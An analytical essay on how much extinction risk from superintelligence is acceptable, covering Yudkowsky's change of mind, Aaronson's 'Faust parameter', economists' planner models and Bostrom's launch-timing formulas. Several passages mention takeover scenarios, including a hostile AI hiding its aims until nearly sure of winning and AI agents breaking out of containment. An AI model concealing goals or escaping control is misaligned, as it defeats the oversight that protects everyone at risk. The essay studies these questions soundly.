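According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000, when he asked whether some people might prefer an AI not to kill them, even if life is meaningless. His answer was that if nothing is right, respecting people's preferences isn't right either. But those people would still have a motive to oppose his project, and he had thought he could prove that nobody had good reason to fight over the singularity. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute, which they had just founded to build a superintelligence. Atkins would probably rather not die, and Yudkowsky felt that someone who was helping out of altruism ought not to regret it. So he started to work out what morality he could give an AI as a backup.

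For a while this "Friendly AI" was only a contingency plan. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says it let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, without having to face one big mistake. His plans changed much less than they should have. Before 2000 he had wanted any superintelligence, by any method that seemed like it might work, and preferably by all of them at once. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources this would take, and a later note on it says that the new institute did not intend to use an open-source method. He gave up that approach but still meant to start programming as soon as the money came in. He also still opposed giving up the technology, and in the table of contents of his 2001 book *Creating Friendly AI* he marked "relinquishment" with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

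Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. It involved a mindless physical effect that made a certain outcome happen by forcing whatever had to come first. Until then he had contrasted human intelligence with natural selection. With this third example, he saw that all three push the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He stopped thinking of intelligence as a sort of wisdom that brings good goals with it, and began to think of it as an engine that could steer towards any outcome.

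He then reexamined his 1997 design. He had claimed in his FAQ that an AI could start with no goals and reason its way to some. He now concluded that his machine would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. This makes sense if a machine collects whatever would be useful for any purpose while it looks for its own, and never finds it.

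In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalls that in late 2002 he stopped and admitted that he was not ready to build an AI and did not know how. This put him at a disadvantage in a field that gave credit for writing code, or for having a company that was about to. He also gave up an excuse he had often used, that more careless projects would win if he slowed down to work on safety. He realised that he was not "being graded on a curve", because even the best project could kill everyone. A company can likewise be safer than every rival and still not be safe enough, so the founders of AI companies who say "better us than them" face the same difficulty.

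Yudkowsky wrote all this about six years later, as a series of lessons in rationality, and he admits that he isn't sure of the order of events. But his earlier writing confirms the change of view. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should aim, roughly, at what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. That makes its goal depend on what people care about, which his early argument had ignored. In December of that year, he mentioned in *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2004) that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences.

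### An unselfish advocate

The motive objection does not fit the young Yudkowsky. In *Dreams of Transcendence*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he wanted "to serve the ultimate good" and hoped this would turn out to mean endless growth for every human being. A teenager's account of his own motives is not strong evidence, and he later admitted that status was part of why he found it hard to stop. But he had accepted that the project might kill him, so a wish to live forever cannot explain why he thought the risk worth taking.

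Yudkowsky even treated this as a safeguard, writing in 1998 that a good philosophy "contradicts you, rather than conforming to your wishes". That is a reasonable check on wishful thinking, but an unwelcome argument can also be false. His selflessness may have made him more dangerous, because anyone who badly wanted to live, as Zoltan Istvan does, would have cared a lot whether the chance of dying was 0% or 90%.

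Yudkowsky had no working AI, so he endangered nobody. He refuses to excuse himself on that ground because he had fully intended to build one. Someone with the same argument and the resources of a large AI company could do enormous harm without any selfish motive, so replacing selfish builders with sincere ones would not prevent it.

### Critics of his later position

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, applies to everyone the lesson Yudkowsky drew for himself in 2002. They argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's will kill everyone, whatever its builders intend, and they call for an international halt. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky had said that the only rule that could have saved him was not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". This rule would be far too strict for most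 technologies. He can defend it here because nobody gets a second try after extinction, but he also has to show that waiting is safer, which he denied when he was worried about nanotechnological war.

The economist Robin Hanson disputes how suddenly the danger would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their long argument about this. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes an objection, apparently Hanson's, to a "local explosion", in which one project's machine starts out weaker than a single person and takes over the world within weeks. He finds it plausible that machines will eventually be better than people at almost every mental task, but not that one of them will pull so far ahead of everything else. A critic writing for Econlib agrees with Yudkowsky that a hostile AI might hide its aims until it was nearly certain of winning, but sides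 with Hanson on speed.

If Hanson is right, people would have more time to notice and correct a dangerous system, and the title of Yudkowsky's book would be much too strong. But his early argument would still fail, because a machine that becomes powerful slowly can also be indifferent to us.

Other critics distrust Yudkowsky's judgement. The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, compares him with a geneticist who believes in the resurrection and calls such beliefs preposterous, but gives no argument against them. A reader commenting on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* raised a better question by asking how much Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence in his current views. The reader added that Yudkowsky still wrote like someone who had never admitted a mistake. He was once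 sure that superintelligence would be good and is now sure that it would be fatal, so he may tend to be overconfident. That record is a reason to check his current argument independently, but the argument doesn't repeat his earlier mistake of assuming that intelligence brings good values.

Another commenter, apparently Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, doubted that the plan would work in practice. He thought that anyone who tried to make AI safe without a concrete design would probably miss important things, and that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AI. A group that insisted on safety first was therefore unlikely to finish first. Someone replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know that your plan will lead to a good outcome. Another reader suggested that if one group solved safety while another built the AI, they might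 combine their work, but the builders would have to wait until the safety work was finished.

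## Scott Aaronson's two per cent, and how much risk of extinction may be accepted

Eliezer Yudkowsky decided in 2002 that nobody should build a superintelligence before knowing it was safe. The AI companies have not been as strict, and few of their employees say how much risk would be too much. One exception is Scott Aaronson, who worked on safety at OpenAI for two years. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in exchange for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

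The answers Aaronson wants include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the true theory of quantum gravity, and an explanation of consciousness. He would not want them if everyone were certain to die straight afterwards, but he might accept a two per cent chance of that. With eight billion people alive, a risk of that size means an expected 160 million deaths, about twice as many as in the Second World War.

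Aaronson said that curiosity and wonder were a central part of why he wanted systems like GPT to exist. He pointed out that ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. He asked whether wonder shouldn't outweigh fear until the harm reached even 0.001% of what people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. This was a fair defence of the chatbots of 2023, but it does not apply to a system that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to count the harm and withdraw the product.

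His other argument is that refusing a frightening technology can also be a disastrous mistake. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were certain that they were saving the world. But he argues that they drove up the cost of nuclear power, which made people rely more on fossil fuels and helped cause climate change.

### The other two per cent

Some readers took 0.02 to be Aaronson's estimate of the danger, rather than the risk he would accept. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, posted that March, he replied that he had never said so, and then gave an estimate that was also about 2%, for the probability that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. The risk a person would accept can still differ from the risk they estimate. For example, a climber who would accept a 2% chance of dying on a mountain may think the actual chance is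 0.5% or 10%.

That December, in *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson explained how he had reached the estimate. Some of his friends might consider 50% a sane figure, and the rest about 0.1%. He took the geometric mean, √(0.5 × 0.001), or about 2.2%, so that both camps would "sneer at me equally". He was joking about the method's rigour, and a number reached this way is weak support for any argument. The estimate covers only the classic scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone in pursuit of a goal such as making paperclips. He thinks an existential catastrophe that involves AI in some way is much more likely, because he expects AI to be involved in almost everything, including any nuclear war.

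That seems to put AI well over his own limit, but the limit should apply to how much AI raises the overall risk. Aaronson thought an existential catastrophe this century was much more than 2% likely even without AI. He also gave a similar or perhaps higher probability that the AI race would play a central role in saving humanity. Suppose the chance of extinction without AI is 10%, and that AI adds two percentage points and removes three. The total falls to 9%, and people get the theorems without accepting any extra risk. The Faust parameter matters only if AI is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, and Aaronson offers little evidence on whether it is.

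Aaronson's estimate was low partly because he doubted that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. He argued that education has improved people's aims as well as their abilities, and that the more moral side in the Second World War attracted the better thinkers. He accepted that a machine might master moral philosophy and still have making paperclips as its only goal, but he thought building such a machine would take some effort. His view is a weaker form of the assumption that Yudkowsky gave up. His evidence comes entirely from humans, who start out with much the same feelings, so it is a poor guide to machines.

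Aaronson has since become more worried. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 post about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he still expected practical bottlenecks to slow a machine that tried to take over the world, but he wanted governments to be more cautious. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptics would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and machines solved famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he says Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes. Neither post gives a new figure for the risk he expects or would accept.

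Aaronson has also had second thoughts about the reward. An OpenAI model appears to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 166 pages that probably no human has yet read and understood. In August 2026 Aaronson asked himself whether he would even want the great problems solved if that meant destroying mathematics as a human practice. In the bargain of 2023, we would all learn the answers, and an unread proof gives people much less than that. The proof also arrived without a catastrophe, so anyone offering the bargain now should ask how many more answers the next models would bring and how much more danger they would add.

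### When the risk recurs

Olle Häggström interprets the Faust parameter as a limit on the extinction risk from continued AI development, with AI's help against other threats as the main benefit. He warns against applying this limit to one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude and Gemini, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If each release independently carries a 2% risk, the chance that at least one of 35 kills everyone is 1 − 0.98³⁵, or about 51%. To keep the total risk from 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

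The releases may not be independent, however. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the whole method of building these systems is fatal, and that otherwise they are all harmless. Then 35 releases together carry the same 2% risk as one. The true risk is probably somewhere between this and the figure for independent releases, since a model that proves harmless is some evidence that the next will be too, but the next is also more capable. Aaronson could fairly reply that he meant 2% for the whole enterprise. In that case all the companies have to share a single 2% allowance, and nobody is tracking how much of it they have used.

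Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Aaronson's argument about nuclear power in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023). He agreed that the campaign against nuclear power had been a mistake, but argued that a reactor accident kills a limited number of people and the survivors can still benefit from the next invention. He imagined ten technologies, each with an even chance of going well or badly. If they are like nuclear power, people will probably end up safe and prosperous after some accidents, but if any failure kills everyone, the chance of surviving all ten is one in 1,024.

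The title refers to the engineer John Kelly's 1956 rule for how much to stake on a favourable bet that can be repeated. Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet at even money on a coin toss that he wins 75% of the time.

- If he stakes everything on each of ten bets, he ends up with $57,700 on average. But he gets there by having a 5.6% chance of $1,024,000 and a 94.4% chance of nothing.
- Kelly's rule for even-money bets is to stake the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is half of what he has. His most likely result is eight wins and two losses, which leaves him with about $6,400, and he can go on betting.

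This doesn't refute the use of expected value. A gambler who values every dollar equally should stake everything, because no other strategy has a higher average return. Most people would refuse because a million dollars is worth less to them than a thousand times as much as a thousand dollars. Humanity also can't follow Kelly's advice to stake only a fraction, because it can't risk only some people on a technology that will kill either everyone or nobody. It can only choose how often to make such bets, and at what odds.

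Someone who favours building superintelligence might say that it is a single gamble, because a safe one would protect people from later dangers, whereas going without it means gambling repeatedly on nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. This is the best version of Aaronson's hope of rescue, and it can justify accepting some risk, but the timing matters. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a safe superintelligence would end that risk, and research cuts the risk of extinction from building one by a tenth each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile while a tenth of the risk from building it is greater than 0.1%, so people should build it once that risk falls to about 1%. If it is 20% today, that will take about 28 years.

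The result is close to Aaronson's figure, but it depends on whose survival is being considered. A government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1% chance each year of being destroyed, would go ahead when the risk of extinction was about 9%. The rest of the world would then face nine times the risk that suited its own interests.

### The social planner's answer

Economists replace the risk a person would accept with the risk a social planner would accept to maximize total welfare. In the simplest model in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner decides how long to use the AI before switching it off for good, after which society lives on the gains.

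The answer depends on diminishing marginal utility, which means that an extra $1,000 does less for someone who is already rich. Jones counts death as 0 and a year of life at today's standard of living as 6, because the risks people take for money suggest that they value a year of life at about six times what they consume in it. Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. Two common assumptions about welfare are:

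- Welfare is 6 + ln *c*. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.7, so enough wealth can raise welfare to any level.
- Welfare is 7 − 1/*c*. Extra wealth loses its value faster, and no amount of it can raise welfare above 7.

Under the first assumption, each extra year of AI adds about 0.1 to welfare and brings a 1% chance of losing everything people have by then. The planner continues until welfare reaches 10, when the expected loss (1% of 10) equals the gain of 0.1. Under the second, the gains from growth shrink quickly while people have more and more to lose, so the planner stops much sooner. The last row of the table assumes that extra wealth loses its value even faster, with welfare equal to 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²).

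| Welfare | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + ln *c* | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 7 − 1/*c* | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

The last figure is close to Aaronson's only by coincidence. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner would not switch the AI on under any of these assumptions, because the first year's expected loss of welfare (0.12) would exceed its gain (0.1). Under the first assumption, doubling a probability that nobody can measure therefore reduces the time the planner should run the AI from forty years to zero.

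Infinite wealth would make little difference to the more cautious planners. With welfare capped at 7, it would raise welfare by only 1 from today's 6, so the planner would accept at most a one in seven chance of extinction to get it. The limit is lower still if people would have grown richer without AI. On the first assumption, however, the planner would accept a 50 per cent chance of extinction if the alternative outcome made people just over 400 times richer. Few people would accept that gamble, which is some evidence against the assumption at such extremes.

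Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than greater wealth does. Extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years extinction would take away, and, unlike extra cars, they don't become less valuable as a person gets more of them. When Jones supposed that AI would also halve the death rate and so double life expectancy, even the cautious planners accepted a risk of about 25 to 30%. This makes the medical promises central to the case for taking the risk, as they are for Nick Bostrom, who compares superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal illness. But the planner should count only the extra years from superintelligence that safer research would not bring.

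Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner model a planner with less control than Jones's, who can switch the AI off. They expect that once AI has taken over the important decisions, people will never get them back. The AI might kill everyone immediately, or much later, after the danger has grown unnoticed or the AI has acquired some new ability. Growiec and Prettner argue that if machines can do all the work, output could grow about as fast as computing power, historically 20 to 30% a year, and they assume that energy shortages will not slow this growth. They also leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. Even though these assumptions favour building such an AI, their planner might refuse to do so at any risk of extinction above zero if welfare has a ceiling.

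They also ask how much the planner would pay to reduce the risk, which is a more useful question than how much risk he would tolerate. If he had no other choice, the planner whose welfare cannot exceed 7 would accept a 5% chance of extinction for AI that made everyone ten times richer, but he would give up more than three-quarters of the new wealth to remove the danger. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety. A company that defends the gamble by pointing to its positive expected value therefore still has to explain why it isn't spending much more to make the gamble safer, or waiting until it is.

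### Hans Jonas's rule

The philosopher Hans Jonas, who considered mortality partly a blessing, would have rejected all these numbers. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he observed that every action is something of a gamble, because nobody can foresee all its effects, and that people always gamble partly with what belongs to others. He allowed this because it is unavoidable, but objected to staking *everything* that others have. He made an exception for a statesman who risks his whole nation in a war to save it from destruction or slavery, but none for humanity, whose existence he said must never be "made a stake in the hazards of action".

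Jonas argued that people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil, so staking everything may be excusable to avert the evil but never to gain the good. He also thought that an individual might have a right to end his own life, but that humanity has no right to end itself, because future people cannot agree to their own non-existence and nobody may presume that they would.

Jonas's distinction separates the two things Aaronson hopes to get from AI. Answers to the greatest questions would be a supreme good, but people have always managed without them. Rescue from nuclear war would avert a supreme evil. Some benefits are harder to classify, because a cure for cancer would avert a great evil for each patient, but humanity has always lived with cancer. Jonas's rule also does not settle cases where the evil to be averted is extinction itself. Humanity's existence is then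 at stake whatever people do, so they have to compare the probabilities after all.

Even where the alternative is safe, the rule looks too strict. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start the First World War. He thinks that chance is greater than 10⁻³⁰. Staying at home carries some risk of this too, so Jonas's rule, read literally, forbids both crossing the street and staying at home.

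A defender of Jonas can say that someone stakes humanity only by making its extinction appreciably more likely than it would otherwise be. This is sensible, but "appreciably" again requires a numerical threshold, which is hard to set. Häggström calculates that a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which is a great many for one technical product. He won't call such a risk forbidden on that ground alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions, and theorists have not agreed on when to stop relying on such calculations. But his limit is far below the present danger from AI, which he puts at 10% or more. One can reject a 10% risk without knowing exactly where the limit falls between one in a million and one in a hundred.

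The builders of the first atomic bomb also had to decide how much risk of extinction to accept. Some of them feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three physicists studied the question and found this very unlikely, though in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The test had gone ahead in July 1945. The novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told her he would have stopped if the danger had been more than about three in a million. Aaronson's 2% is nearly 7,000 times as high. Compton's colleagues were also trying to win a world war, and they could calculate the danger from known physics, which nobody can yet do for superintelligence.

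### Whose tolerance counts

Häggström reads Aaronson as treating the acceptable risk as a matter of individual judgement. That would be fine if each person bore only the risk he accepted. A climber may take a 2% chance of dying to reach a summit, but she may not impose that risk on strangers without their consent. In the legend, Faust pledges only his own soul. The risk Aaronson accepts would also fall on people who have never wondered about quantum gravity and may not want the reward.

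Aaronson responded to the question of who gave OpenAI the right to release its models by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars, and by what right anyone would now take generative AI away. His first question is a good reply to people who object to any large change they did not vote for. It does not settle the objection about extinction, because people survived the introduction of cars and could demand seat belts and speed limits. His second question also deserves an answer, because a ban would take something from people who want it and would need government force, as he says the war on drugs did. Those who would forbid superintelligence owe an explanation to anyone it might have cured. However, people could lift the ban if it proved to be a mistake, whereas they could not reverse extinction.

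Letting people act on the highest risk they would accept overrides the judgement of those who would accept less. Suppose three people could each build a superintelligence. They agree that the risk of extinction is 10%, but the most they would accept is 0.1%, 2% and 20%. The third goes ahead, and the other two bear a risk they reject. Better evidence might help if they disagreed about the size of the risk, but they disagree only about how much to accept. The average of their limits is about 7%, still far more than two of them would accept. A planner would treat the three impartially but would still impose the risk on anyone who refused it.

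Aaronson did not claim to speak for everyone. He called his figure a confession, and in his second post he admitted that he did not yet know "whether I'm on the humans' side or the alien's" in a losing war with an alien intelligence. He may deserve credit for honesty, but people whose lives were at stake would want a representative who was sure he was on their side.

Aaronson also had no power to impose his bargain. Dario Amodei has some, and he puts the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. That estimate covers more than extinction, but it is at least five times the risk Aaronson said he might accept. Neither man's willingness to accept a risk entitles him to impose it on others. The authority would have to come from the people who share the risk, as the signatories of a 2025 statement on superintelligence argue.

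## Nick Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Scott Aaronson said he might accept a 2% risk of extinction in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) considers the chance to avoid death, which most people want more. He calculates that people alive today could gain from accepting a risk far above 2%, because nearly all of them will otherwise die within decades. His calculation gives equal weight to the lives of a sick farmer and the head of an AI company. This makes it the strongest case that hurrying to build superintelligence would serve everyone alive, not only those who are eager for it.

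### Surgery or Russian roulette

Roman Yampolskiy and other critics have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, and humanity has no such option. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. Surgery could kill him, but if it succeeds, he will have many years in better health. He might reasonably wait for a more skilful surgeon, though he could die while waiting.

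In this analogy the disease is everything people now die of, above all ageing. Bostrom expects a superintelligence that does what people want to cure diseases and restore the old to youthful vigour. He points out that without one, 170,000 people die every day. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he says one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Hans Jonas held that people may stake everything only to avert a supreme evil, and the analogy treats ordinary death as such an evil.

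The daily deaths are a good reason not to delay superintelligence without some benefit, and they can be used to calculate how large that benefit must be. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would mean about 62 million deaths, assuming superintelligence would have prevented them all. Extinction would kill eight billion people. Counting deaths alone, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 62 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who expects a year of safety research to lower the risk by more than that can accept the argument from daily deaths and still want to wait.

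Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, so his calculation does not count people who might be born later. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds or the chance that we live in a simulation. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned an impersonal analysis but dropped it because the text was getting too long, and he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers.

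### Now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%, and stays there. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

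(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years of life only to 60, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk of killing everyone would be 33% on this measure.

These limits only compare launching with never launching. A patient might prefer an operation with a 97% death rate to certain death, but he would be foolish to have it today if the death rate will be 20% in a few years. The 97% limit also depends on valuing a year of life in 3000 as much as next year. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, as Bostrom supposes in a later model, 40 years are worth about 18 present years and 1,400 years about 33. The highest acceptable risk then falls to 44%.

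### How long to wait

The more useful question is when to launch, given that safety research reduces the risk but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic model, the wait that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *t*\* is the best number of years to wait.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
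- *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).
- *m*₀ is each person's yearly risk of dying before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the formula gives zero or less, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Then *r* is about 0.105, and *t*\* is ln(0.5 × 0.130/0.0243)/0.105, or about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. Launching today would give people an average of 700 more years, and waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910. Waiting until the risk is 1% would take 37 years and give them only about 570, because in this model most of them would die first. So by this measure, launching today with a 50% chance of killing everyone is better than waiting until that chance is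 1%.

The 18.6% doesn't depend on the starting risk. After *t* years the risk is *p*₀ × e^(−*rt*), and putting *t*\* into this expression makes *p*₀ cancel out. Whenever waiting is best at all, the risk at launch is therefore

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

A higher starting risk means a longer wait, but people should accept the same risk at the end of it, because they should wait until the loss from waiting another year equals the gain. When the risk has fallen to 18.6%, one more year of research makes a safe launch about 2 percentage points more likely. But each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing a launch with an 81% chance of working, which is a loss of about 2 points.

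The next table shows this risk for several rates of progress, along with the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at launch, if waiting is best | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
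| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When research is slow, the best policy is to hurry, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. Häggström is appalled that launching immediately can be the best policy even at a 95% risk of killing everyone. He is right that this happens in the basic model, but only if research makes no progress at all. Even the 18.6% risk in the main example is slightly higher than the one in six chance of losing a round of Russian roulette.

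### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in stages. In the same example of a 50% risk falling by a tenth a year:

- If people discount the future by 3% a year, the centuries they might gain are worth less to them now, and the best wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, people lose more by waiting, and the wait falls to 6.7 years.
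- If each extra year of life is also worth somewhat less than the one before, the wait is 8.4 years. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Some might refuse even if winning also brought a bonus year, which would make the toss a good bet if all years were equally valuable.

The risk at launch is about 15% in the first case, 25% in the second and 21% in the third. These changes partly cancel out, and Bostrom concludes that his basic result is robust. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because all three variations still assume that only present people's own lives count.

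The model also limits the risk that an enormous benefit can justify. With 3% discounting and risk falling by a tenth a year, people should not launch immediately at a risk above about 34%, even if life afterwards would be infinitely good. A better future makes it more important to survive to reach it, and safety research makes survival more likely. Advocates who describe ever more wonderful futures therefore give little reason to hurry unless the risk is already fairly low.

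### A pause once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to make moderate progress until AGI exists, since researchers can only study weaker systems until then. Once they have AGI, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work, so he supposes that the risk would fall very fast for weeks or months and quickly for about another year. After that, the easy problems would be solved and progress would slow down. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists and then launch it. Sometimes it is even worth speeding up the work before AGI to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

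In another version of the calculation, the finished system's risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail a test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system, but Bostrom says they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one and are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results.

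All this depends on somebody being able to pause when AGI arrives. Suppose a system arrives with a 30% risk of killing everyone, and a two-year pause would cut that to 10%. If there is an even chance that competition will prevent the pause, the expected risk is 20%. Hurrying towards AGI may well make a pause less likely, because companies that have raced each other will have small leads and little trust. Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead on safety, but he says it is unclear who leads and that any lead is only a few months. Several of his scenarios call for a longer pause than that.

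Bostrom is also wary of government-imposed pauses. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work underground or into the military, require an oppressive system of control, or become permanent. Computers would also keep improving during a pause, so progress might be dangerously sudden once it ended. These are all real possibilities, but he lists fourteen ways a pause could go wrong and gives no comparable list for moving too fast.

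### The old and the young

Everyone in this model faces the same chance of dying, so an egoist of average age would get the same answers from it as someone who cared equally about all eight billion people. Real people's chances of dying differ, and these differences affect the result more than the refinements do.

A yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day. People have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of their deaths will come towards the end of that time. With the actual rate of about 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of about 20 years instead of 9.4, and a launch at about 6% risk instead of 18.6%. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, so the best wait on his other assumptions is probably between 9.4 and 20 years.

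The average also hides a conflict between old and young people. For a man with five years left to live, the formula favours launching at once, even at a 50% risk. But a healthy ten-year-old in a rich country is less likely to die this year than the rejuvenated adults in Bostrom's future. She loses almost nothing by waiting for now, and each year of research makes her safer. The surgery analogy fits the old man well, but the child is much closer to someone forced to play Russian roulette.

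Bostrom acknowledges that people of different ages have different interests, and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, and many of them can't wait for better odds. This is a serious argument, but it identifies the worst off by how people would fare without superintelligence. If the launch kills everyone, the worst off are the children, who will have had the shortest lives.

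Some people think about seventy years is a full life and that more would add little. Bostrom says this "full cup" view would significantly lengthen the best wait, but he rejects it. He thinks it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living. But someone can agree that death at 85 is a great loss and still think death at ten is a greater one.

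### The assumed 1,400 years

In an online discussion of the paper, several readers complained that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. One claimed that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. But under the formula, even if people lived forever after a successful launch (*m*₁ = 0), the risk at launch in the main example would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The figure matters much more when it is small. With 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait is about 19.5 years, and the risk at launch is 6.4%.

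The assumption that every survivor would get the treatment is more doubtful. If each survivor had only a one in ten chance of getting it, and otherwise lived another 40 years, survivors would live another 176 years on average, and the limit in the choice between now and never would fall from 97% to 77%. Some readers also feared that a superintelligence under the control of a few powerful people would leave everyone else in permanent servitude. In the model, a launch either kills everyone or lengthens everyone's life, so the model leaves out outcomes worse than death.

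People may also be able to live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing medicine would make it sensible to wait much longer. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he says, they could wait 50 years for a much safer launch with less risk to themselves than a ten-year wait carries today. In the basic model, if medicine alone reduced the death rate to *m*₁, the risk worth accepting for a longer life would fall to zero. Ray Kurzweil expects longevity escape velocity by 2032. If he is right, and the AI needed to reach it falls short of superintelligence, most people now alive have little medical reason to hurry.

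One reader objected that Bostrom models the pace of safety research in detail but never estimates the likelihood of advances in longevity medicine. Replying to a different reader, who had recommended cryonics, Bostrom said that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to gain time, but that it has been slow so far and that getting expensive treatments to enough people might be hard. That is a reasonable guess, but so much depends on this possibility that he should have estimated it.

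### Future people

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom had argued for safety over speed because each year's delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. Since galaxies last for billions of years, he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. According to the forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he also estimated that a future in which humans settle space could support more than 10²³ human lives.

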